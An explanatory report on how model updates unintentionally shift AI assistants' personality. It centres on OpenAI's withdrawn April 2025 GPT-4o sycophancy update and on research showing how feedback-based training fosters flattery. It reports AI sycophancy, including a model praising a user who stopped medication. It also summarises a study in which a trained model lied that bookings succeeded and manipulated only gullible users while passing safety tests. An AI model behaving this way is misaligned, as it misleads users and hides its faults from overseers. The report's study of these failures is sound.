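# Personality shifts from model updates that release testing missed

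## What a model update changes and how it is tested before release

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, large neural networks that produce text. The companies revise these models after launch, often several times a year, and an update can change how the assistant treats people. It may start to flatter them, give less thorough answers or pick up an odd verbal habit. Companies intend some of these changes and learn of others from their users. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of what was true or good for them.

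### How a model comes by its manner

An assistant learns its manner from data rather than having it programmed line by line. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) compares the process to training a dog. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Given "instead of turning left, she turned", it should predict "right". Over billions of sentences it learns grammar, many facts, some ability to reason and some of the biases in the text. It can then continue a passage, but it has no settled way of responding to a person who wants help.

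Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company does this in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of good answers, some by people and some by existing models. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on its own answers:

1. The training software gives the model a prompt, and the model writes responses to it.
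2. One or more reward signals score each response. A reward signal is a single source of scores, for example a second model that acts as a grader, or users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.
3. The software adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

OpenAI scores a model's answers using many signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Someone has to decide how much each signal counts. In the simplest scheme, the total score is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is the score from one signal and each w is its weight.

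Changing only the weights can change which kind of answer training favours, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a terse answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for how much users like it, while a chatty answer with a small mistake scores 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on liking, the terse answer scores higher overall, by 0.82 to 0.74. With equal weights, the chatty answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.70, so training would push the model towards chattiness.

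Companies also train a model's manner directly. In Interconnects' *Character training*, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes this as the part of post-training that shapes how a model responds rather than the content of its responses. He quotes Amanda Askell on the process at Anthropic, where staff write down a trait and the model invents relevant questions, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Human researchers then closely check how each trait affects the model's behaviour. In early 2025, Lambert considered this work closer to an art than to engineering and found almost no public research on it.

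An update is usually a new round of post-training. OpenAI often develops many small adjustments to the training process, tests each one separately, combines them into one new model, and evaluates that model for launch.

A company can change an assistant more quickly, without changing the model, by editing its system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude apps supplies current information, such as which products the company sells, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises this prompt from time to time, but the revisions do not affect developers who connect their own software to the model through its programming interface (the API). OpenAI also changed a system prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, according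 to its *Model Release Notes*.

### What "personality" means for an assistant

ChatGPT lets users choose from a set of personalities, and OpenAI's help page shows how each one would answer the same message. One sample message is "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?" The "Efficient" personality replies that the user is "assuming intent from silence" and that an hour's wait is not unusual. The "Friendly" one begins "Probably. But that's not a moral failing", attributes the worry to how brains fill in blanks, and suggests setting the thought aside. Both replies make the same point about the hour, but a nervous person would presumably react to them differently.

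An update can shift the default in much the same way. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), which announced a deliberately warmer model, shows old and new answers to a stressed user who wanted tips for relaxing. GPT-5 went straight to a list, while GPT-5.1 Instant opened with "I've got you, Ron" before giving a fairly similar list.

In this report, personality means the stable manner in which an assistant treats its users: its tone and warmth, how easily it agrees, how much effort it makes, and its verbal habits. OpenAI defines personality more narrowly, as style and tone, and says that choosing a different one changes neither what ChatGPT can do nor its safety rules. That definition suits a settings menu, but updates require a wider one because post-training can also change how readily a model agrees with people and how much work it puts in, and both affect the substance of its answers.

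### One name, many models

The names "ChatGPT" and "GPT-4o" have each referred to more than one version. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model launched in May 2024.

Some of these changes went in opposite directions. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that GPT-4o had become more enthusiastic with emojis, and in March that it was using fewer. Other announcements gave users very little information. In August 2024 the company wrote only that users tended to prefer the new version, and admitted that it was still working out how to measure and describe such changes in detail. In mid-February 2025, after a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Lambert noticed what he considered the biggest change in feel he had seen between intermediate versions of a model. The new GPT-4o was chipper and often brought up past chats. He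 complained in Interconnects that the change was almost entirely undocumented, and the release notes have no entry for a GPT-4o update between 29 January and 27 March.

Developers can protect themselves from model updates by requesting a snapshot, a fixed version of a model with its own identifier. They can also request a name that the provider reassigns to new snapshots. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes one such name, "chat-latest", which refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company pointed it to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A program that used this name would have switched models four times in about five months with no change to its code.

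A model's name does not always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can move to a newer one. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot and will never change. This guarantee covers only the model, not the software around it, which includes the router that directs requests, the safety filters, and the step that picks each word from the model's probabilities. Anthropic warns that changes to this software occasionally produce small differences in behaviour.

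### The checks before release

In May 2025, OpenAI described its release process while explaining the GPT-4o failure that April. It ran four kinds of checks on each finished candidate model.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Could it block a launch at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Scores, which serve as a proxy for usefulness to users | OpenAI did not describe them as blocking |
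| Expert spot checks | Long hands-on sessions with experienced staff | Impressions of how the model feels to use | No; staff weighed them against the other results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly the kinds of harm a malicious user might attempt; also high-stakes questions, for example on suicide or health | A judgement on whether the model meets the safety bar | Yes, though tests for made-up facts and deception mostly just tracked progress |
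| Small A/B tests | Real use by a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, preferences between paired answers, patterns of use | No; the results informed the decision |

Offline evaluations are the most repeatable of the four because staff can give the old and new models the same prompts before any user is involved. Outsiders see little of these evaluations, and Lambert guesses in Interconnects that a leading laboratory has ten or more finer-grained internal tests for every public benchmark.

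The spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", are meant to catch problems that test scores miss. Model designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly talk with the candidate model at length and assess whether its answers feel helpful and respectful. OpenAI concedes that this takes some judgement and taste. A spot check can find a fault that no one had thought to test for, but the result is an opinion, which is hard to weigh against good test scores.

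Safety evaluations include two more demanding procedures for the most capable models. The first tests whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The second is red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI also uses red teaming for risky new products. A routine update to an existing model's tone would not obviously require either procedure.

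The A/B test comes last, once OpenAI has run its safety checks and thinks the candidate may be an improvement. Some users get the new model while others keep the old one, and the company compares the totals for the two groups. It is the only one of the four checks that involves ordinary users, and it mainly measures what they liked and how much they used the model.

Only the safety evaluations could formally stop a release, and they tested mostly whether the model would help with harmful acts. A model that had become too eager to please could pass them. Staff had to judge the rest of the model's manner from mixed evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that its review of general behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its review of recognised safety risks, and promised to make personality problems launch-blocking too, meaning they could stop a release by themselves.

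### What counts as a missed shift

A missed shift is a change in personality that an update caused, that its makers did not intend, and that their checks did not stop before release. It still counts if a tester noticed something odd and the company released the model anyway. Several other things can look the same to a user:

- **An intended change that users dislike.** GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 with a more businesslike tone than GPT-4o, and TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality* describes a backlash that forced OpenAI to give paying users the older model back.
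- **A system prompt edit.** In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep most final answers under 100 words. Together with other prompt changes this hurt the quality of its code, and the company reversed the edit four days later, as it recounts in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.
- **A fault in the serving software.** InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) covers three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One of them affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour.
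- **A silent switch to another model.** In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that hands individual messages on emotional topics to a different model. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, according to a statement by its head, Nick Turley, that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, but The Decoder reported that users got no notice otherwise.
- **A change that users only imagine.** The same model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so a run of poor answers may pass for an update.

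Even the company has difficulty telling these apart. When users complained about Claude Code in March 2026, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problem. The complaints had three separate causes, which affected different users at different times and so looked like one vague decline. One was a bug that kept deleting the record of Claude's earlier reasoning. It made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive, which a user could easily have mistaken for a change of character.

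The 2025 bugs had also slipped past Anthropic's evaluations. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company attributes this partly to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes. Complaints are good evidence that something has changed, but they don't reliably identify what changed. To establish that testing missed a shift, someone has to trace the change to the model itself, and the company holds the training records that would settle the question.

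## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, from candidate to rollback

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is one of the few whose internal testing outsiders can follow in some detail. OpenAI published two explanations within about a week of the launch. Seven months later, in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) described how staff had chosen and tested the new version. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their account matches OpenAI's on most of the sequence of events but differs on how clearly staff had warned about the model.

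Inside OpenAI, the new version went by the name HH and the version before it by GG.

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 27 March | OpenAI releases GG |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts rolling out HH |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout finishes, and Sam Altman announces the update on X |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and, late that night, changes the system prompt as a stopgap |
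| Monday 28 April | The ChatGPT teams meet to find the cause, and the rollback begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback reaches free users first and then paying users; OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a full postmortem |

### How OpenAI chose HH

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He came from consumer technology companies and had pushed OpenAI to measure how often people used its product. He says this was controversial among colleagues in early 2023. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important metric.

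Engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o. Each had a slightly different training recipe, meant to improve science, coding or vaguer qualities such as intuition. The version OpenAI released also combined changes to how the model learned from user feedback, to its memory and to the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

Staff first narrowed the candidates to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations. OpenAI admits that none of its pre-release evaluations tested for sycophancy, so a candidate would have lost no points at this stage for flattering people. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as models that mirror their users and users who come to rely on a model emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

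This gap was odd because OpenAI had already told its models not to flatter. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, quotes a passage from the Model Spec. Under that passage, the assistant should act as a firm sounding board for people's ideas and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

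HH then stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI wrote more cautiously that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Neither the company nor the reporters say how many users were in the trial or how large HH's lead was, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence was.

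HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. The team's verdict was that HH felt off. It was too keen to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. If the reporters have the order right, the team was objecting to a candidate that had already beaten its rivals with real users. (OpenAI's general description of its process lists the spot checks before the A/B tests, but it doesn't say when they took place in this case.)

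OpenAI describes its decision as a choice between favourable test results and the subjective impressions of some expert testers. The offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. The company launched HH because users in the trial had responded well, and a week later it said this was "the wrong call". Nobody has said publicly who made the decision, or whether anyone proposed delaying HH to look into the testers' complaint. OpenAI could have withheld HH because of the complaint, but it did not yet treat personality problems as reasons to block a launch.

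### What the testers had warned about

OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", because some of the testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. It added that some testers had found the behaviour slightly off, and that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

Three of the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said that the Model Behavior team had created an internal Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

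Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI may have counted only what testers wrote down as part of their sessions as formal findings, which would leave out comments in a Slack channel. The two complaints also overlap. An objection that a model validates users in over-the-top language is a complaint about tone and also a fair description of sycophancy.

The kind of mistake OpenAI made depends on what the decision-makers heard. If they heard only that the model felt a bit off, they gave too little weight to a vague signal, but if they heard that the team responsible for tone thought HH was sycophantic, they knowingly released a model with a fault that went against the Model Spec.

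Either account could be skewed. OpenAI wrote its account within a week of the rollback and could consult its own records, but the milder version also suited it better. The employees spoke months later, after the launch had become notorious and families had sued the company, and people tend to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. The reporters don't give a date for the channel, although they place it before the launch in their story. Still, three people described it, and a channel is a more specific thing to remember than a feeling of unease. Some staff had probably identified the problem by name before 24 April. It is much less certain that the people who made the decision heard it described in those terms.

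An article on the DeepLearning.AI website, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, gives a third version, in which testers "had been told to focus on tone and style". That would mean poor instructions caused the oversight. OpenAI's postmortem doesn't support this version, because it mentions the testers' concerns but not what they had been told to look for.

Most criticism at the time started from OpenAI's own account. In *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, Franzen (2025) found most striking the company's admission that experts had warned it and that it had sided with a larger group of ordinary users. He asked Altman on X why a company would employ expert testers if it did not give their views more weight than those of ordinary users, and had received no answer when he published.

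### What users were told, and what they saw

OpenAI presented HH as a modest improvement. The release note of 25 April mentions better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", which were supposed to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. The note gave no indication that the model would praise users more. Altman wrote on X that the update had improved both intelligence and personality.

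Complaints began almost at once. By 26 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for heavy flattery) and promised a fix. In OpenAI's own chronology, the company spent two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April, at least a day after Altman's admission, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended.

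Users posted replies such as these:

- Someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it "has potential".
- Another user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of several cows and cats. CNN (2025) reported the answer, in which ChatGPT told the user that valuing the toaster more was not wrong, "just revealing".
- A third user claimed to have stopped taking medication and gone on a spiritual journey. ChatGPT replied "I am so proud of you" and said that it honoured the journey. OpenAI declined to comment on this case to the BBC, as reported by Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

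The first two are jokes, as were many others. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, describes people on X and Reddit baiting the model into ridiculous answers. Screenshots like these are weak evidence of a shift because they don't show how the previous version would have answered the same message, or how often HH behaved this way with people who weren't trying to provoke it.

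OpenAI's description is better evidence, since the company could compare the two models and had little reason to exaggerate. It said HH was noticeably more sycophantic and that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The medication reply fits that description better than the cereal cafe example does.

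Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, answered questions on Reddit shortly after the rollback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that she said some users had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-rich personality, especially for brainstorming and design, while others had found it off-putting. OpenAI has not published the share of users who complained. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a very loud protest could have come from a small fraction of them.

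### The patch and the rollback

Changing the system prompt was the fastest remedy available. OpenAI did this late on Sunday night, and one of its model designers, Aidan McLaughlin, announced a "first fix" on Monday, VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) reported.

OpenAI did not publish the system prompt, but an outsider known for getting around models' restrictions had obtained the versions from before and after the change. Willison (2025) compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

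OpenAI confirmed that the system prompt's line about vibes did not cause the episode, although this comparison suggested that it had. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. McLaughlin had encouraged the mistaken explanation by writing that OpenAI had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison believed it at first, then added a correction that included both points. The new prompt wording was a temporary measure while the company replaced the model. HH therefore counts as a personality shift that testing missed, not as a system prompt edit gone wrong.

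The patch could not fully fix the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, argued that prompting alone cannot easily remove sycophancy a model has learned in training, because the behaviour is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Jang wrote on Reddit that system prompts are too blunt a tool to teach a model something as delicate as how to disagree gracefully. OpenAI says the patch reduced much of the harm, but it has released no measurements.

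The full rollback began on Monday and took around 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), Altman wrote on Tuesday that the process had started the night before and was complete for free users, and that paying users would follow, hopefully later that day. Because the rollback ran from Monday into Tuesday, some outlets date it to 28 April and others to the 29th. HH had been in service for about five days, from the first user to the last, and had run with its original system prompt for more than three of them.

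### What the rollback restored

OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. It did not name the version in either of its explanations, and outlets have since named different ones.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the version OpenAI restored as GG, from late March. The Wall Street Journal article in To Vima also refers to a March version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a snapshot from November 2024.

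OpenAI much more likely rolled back to the March version, GG. The Times and the Journal both had sources inside the company, and OpenAI's postmortem refers to "the previous GPT-4o version", which fits GG. Going back to November would have discarded the improvements from at least two later updates, those of January and March 2025. The November date may be a mistake caused by how OpenAI labels its models. When the company released GG, it made it available to developers only as "chatgpt-4o-latest" and said that a dated version would follow in the coming weeks. Someone looking for the previous dated snapshot could easily have chosen the November one.

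The restored model, GG, also had a sycophancy problem. Altman's post on the Sunday night had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for making the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the plural includes GG. At least one outlet, eWeek, traced the trouble to the update of 27 March. To Vima reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI went back no further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding that the company did not want to lose.

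Users had received little warning about GG either. In its release note of 27 March, OpenAI called it more intuitive, creative and collaborative, and reported that early testers found it better at understanding what people meant. Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, on the day of the release, that the notes for what looked like a significant upgrade amounted to a single tweet.

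The drift towards flattery may have started before GG. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and believed it was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked some of his senior staff to look into it. Since GG came out only on 27 March, many of these emails probably concerned earlier versions. Nathan Lambert had also noticed in February that GPT-4o had become chipper. This doesn't prove that the model was already becoming more flattering, because a growing product will attract more strange emails whatever its tone, but it suggests that HH may have been a large step in a longer trend.

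On this reading, the rollback undid only the last step of the trend. OpenAI could accurately call GG more balanced because HH was so sycophantic. GG had drawn far less protest, perhaps because its flattery was easier to overlook. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, made a similar point in a post quoted by VentureBeat. He argued that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and that a more skilful sycophant would be harder to detect.

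It is unclear how long GG stayed in use unchanged. Altman had promised further fixes to the model's personality in the days after the rollback. OpenAI's release notes list no later change to GPT-4o's personality before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025, only a 12 May adjustment to its image-generation instructions. But OpenAI had left GPT-4o's February update out of the notes, so it may also have changed the personality without listing it.

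### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI published its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April. In it, the company attributed the failure to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The post does not mention the A/B test, the expert testers or the decision to launch. Willison (2025), in a piece also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, found the post relatively thin and thought it more notable that OpenAI had written about a personality bug on its news site at all.

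In its postmortem of 2 May, OpenAI disclosed that testers had been uneasy about the update and acknowledged that it had chosen to launch anyway. A reader of the earlier post could reasonably have concluded that something had gone wrong in training and that nobody had known until users complained. OpenAI also gave the results of each check and named a specific change to the training, an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs up and down. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together tipped the model into sycophancy.

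The proposed remedies changed as well. In the first post, OpenAI promised to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and extend its evaluations and user testing. It also said that users would be able to choose from several default personalities and adjust the model's behaviour during conversations, and that it would look for more democratic ways to shape the default. These features would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing HH, though they might have spared some people an irritating assistant.

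In the postmortem, OpenAI turned to the release process itself and promised to:

1. Approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts as launch-blocking. The company committed itself to blocking launches on the strength of qualitative evidence, even when the A/B test looked good.
2. Add an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which users who had volunteered could try a model and give direct feedback before its release.
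3. Give spot checks and other hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
4. Improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add evaluations for sycophancy to the release process.
5. Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec in areas that existing evaluations did not cover well.
6. Announce updates to ChatGPT's models even when the changes seem subtle, and explain their known limitations.

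OpenAI also said it would give more attention to people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. It was partly admitting that a change of tone its staff regarded as minor had reached a very large number of people at once, including some who were asking the model for advice about their health or relationships.

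The first of the six promises bears most directly on what happened in April. OpenAI had let good A/B test results outweigh the complaint that HH felt off, and it now promised to block launches over complaints of that kind. But it did not specify how strong a tester's unease would have to be, or who would make the final decision if the A/B test results were good. It also set no deadlines for the other changes. Outsiders can check the release notes to see whether OpenAI announces its updates, but they will normally be unable to tell whether it has abandoned a launch because a tester disliked the model.

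## How training changes personality without anyone intending it

OpenAI has explained only briefly how HH, the GPT-4o version it withdrew in April 2025, became so sycophantic. According to its postmortem, the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, the memory changes and the fresher data together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, though OpenAI considers this feedback useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

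OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish the weights, describe the primary signal, explain how fresher data could have contributed, or report retraining the model without one of the changes to see whether the flattery went away. It had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad increase. The diagnosis is a reasonable hypothesis from people who could see the training records. Outsiders can check whether the mechanism works in principle and whether similar training has had similar effects elsewhere.

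### Two changes that each look safe

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the user-feedback signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the honest reply leads by

0.3(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.3 − 0.7w.

The honest reply leads by 0.3 when feedback has no weight, and still leads by 0.09 when feedback has a weight of 0.3.

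Now suppose a separate team improves the model's memory, so the model can fit its compliments to what it remembers about the user. This adds 0.1 to the flattering reply's score. On its own, the change would leave the honest reply ahead by 0.2. With both changes, the honest reply's lead is 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, so training favours flattery.

An engineer who tested either change alone would have found that the honest reply still scored higher. Without the memory change, the flattering reply would score higher only if feedback made up more than about 43% of the total weight. The memory change lowers that threshold to about 29%, just below the 30% in the example.

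### How small score differences become large changes in behaviour

Reinforcement learning can turn small differences in reward into large differences in how often a model gives each kind of reply, so even a reward deficit of 0.01 could lead to a change that users notice.

Companies usually add a penalty for moving too far from the old model, so that training does not wreck what the model already does well. If training maximises the reward minus this penalty, the ideal result is

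p(reply) ∝ p_old(reply) × exp(R(reply)/β),

where p_old is the old model's probability of writing the reply, R is the total reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. (The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": the probabilities still have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1.) Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, although their β is the inverse of the one here.

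In the invented example, suppose the old model is equally likely to write either reply and β is 0.05. The odds of an honest reply over a flattering one are then exp(lead/0.05).

| Changes made | Honest reply's lead | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| Memory only | 0.20 | 1.8% |
| User feedback only | 0.09 | 14% |
| Both | −0.01 | 55% |

The memory change alone adds less than two percentage points of flattery, and the feedback signal alone adds about 14. The combined model shows 55% flattery, compared with the roughly 16% that adding the two effects would predict, because rewards are exponentiated and so their effects on the odds multiply.

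The result also depends heavily on β. With a penalty ten times as strong, the share of flattering replies would range only from 35% to just over 50%, because training could hardly move the model from its starting point.

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, and acknowledge that real training has neither, so it only approximates this formula. Under those assumptions, they prove that training makes a model agree more with a user's false belief exactly when the average value of exp(R/β) is higher for its agreeing replies than for its correcting ones. If training pressure is weak, this means that agreeing replies score higher on average. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can be enough, even if corrections score higher on average.

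Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. The same training could therefore make a model more honest on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority, and an average score might show little change.

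### Training on users' reactions

Researchers had warned about training models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings five months before HH. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted help with a booking, while others discussed politics or a temptation such as drug use.

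Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged users who wanted to do something dangerous, and it told people that failed bookings had gone through. In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and behaved normally with everyone else.

Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. The obvious remedies were also unreliable:

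- **Adding safety data.** Even when such data made up as much as 75% of the training examples, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests.
- **Filtering the examples.** A second model removed conversations that it judged harmful. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour increase in Google's Gemma-2 models too, including one with 27 billion parameters. All their users were simulated, though, and some were written to be gullible. The experiment shows what a model can learn from bad ratings, but it didn't measure how often real people give them.

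In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the missing experiment with real people. They used Meta AI, a chatbot whose users can react to a message with a heart, which about one message in a thousand receives. The researchers trained a second model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward signal, alongside signals for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). They made three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts, then compared them in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

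| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who was typing gibberish. It had learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

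This is the best evidence that OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because Han and colleagues changed one weight and the assistant's personality changed with it. The case still differs from HH, since the feedback was a heart rather than a thumbs-up and the researchers measured tone and farewells more than sycophancy. They found that their heart predictor was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so it would have done little to prevent pleasant errors. They detected the change in tone partly by reading conversations, a method they say does not scale. The A/B result alone would have looked like a success, because hearts had risen from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages.

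Another Meta team had problems with an update even though it did not use clicks as the main reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward model learned from trained annotators' choices between replies. It rated version 12's replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time on conversations from ordinary users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. In the A/B test, a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters fell by 2.9%.

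Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model past the point where the reward model's scores were reliable. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. They also count superficial habits, such as emojis and stock phrases, after each stage of training, which can help them trace a verbal tic to its source before users see it.

### What graders and memory can add

Training signals other than user feedback can also favour agreement. Companies use language models as graders, and someone has to write the instructions that define a good answer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether well-meant instructions could make a model more sycophantic.

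The researchers chose 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded it anyway. Those for social harmony told the grader to favour replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model twice for each value, once with instructions promoting the value and once with instructions promoting its opposite.

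After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and grew as training continued. For supportiveness, the final gap was 6 points. These effects are modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce them. When they chose 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. A grader that rewards kindness can therefore push a model towards agreement, depending on how the instructions define kindness.

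The same researchers provided some of the evidence about memory that OpenAI lacked in 2025. They gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, questions designed to invite undeserved agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing a matching profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long conversation separated the profile from the question, the increase over a plain question shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

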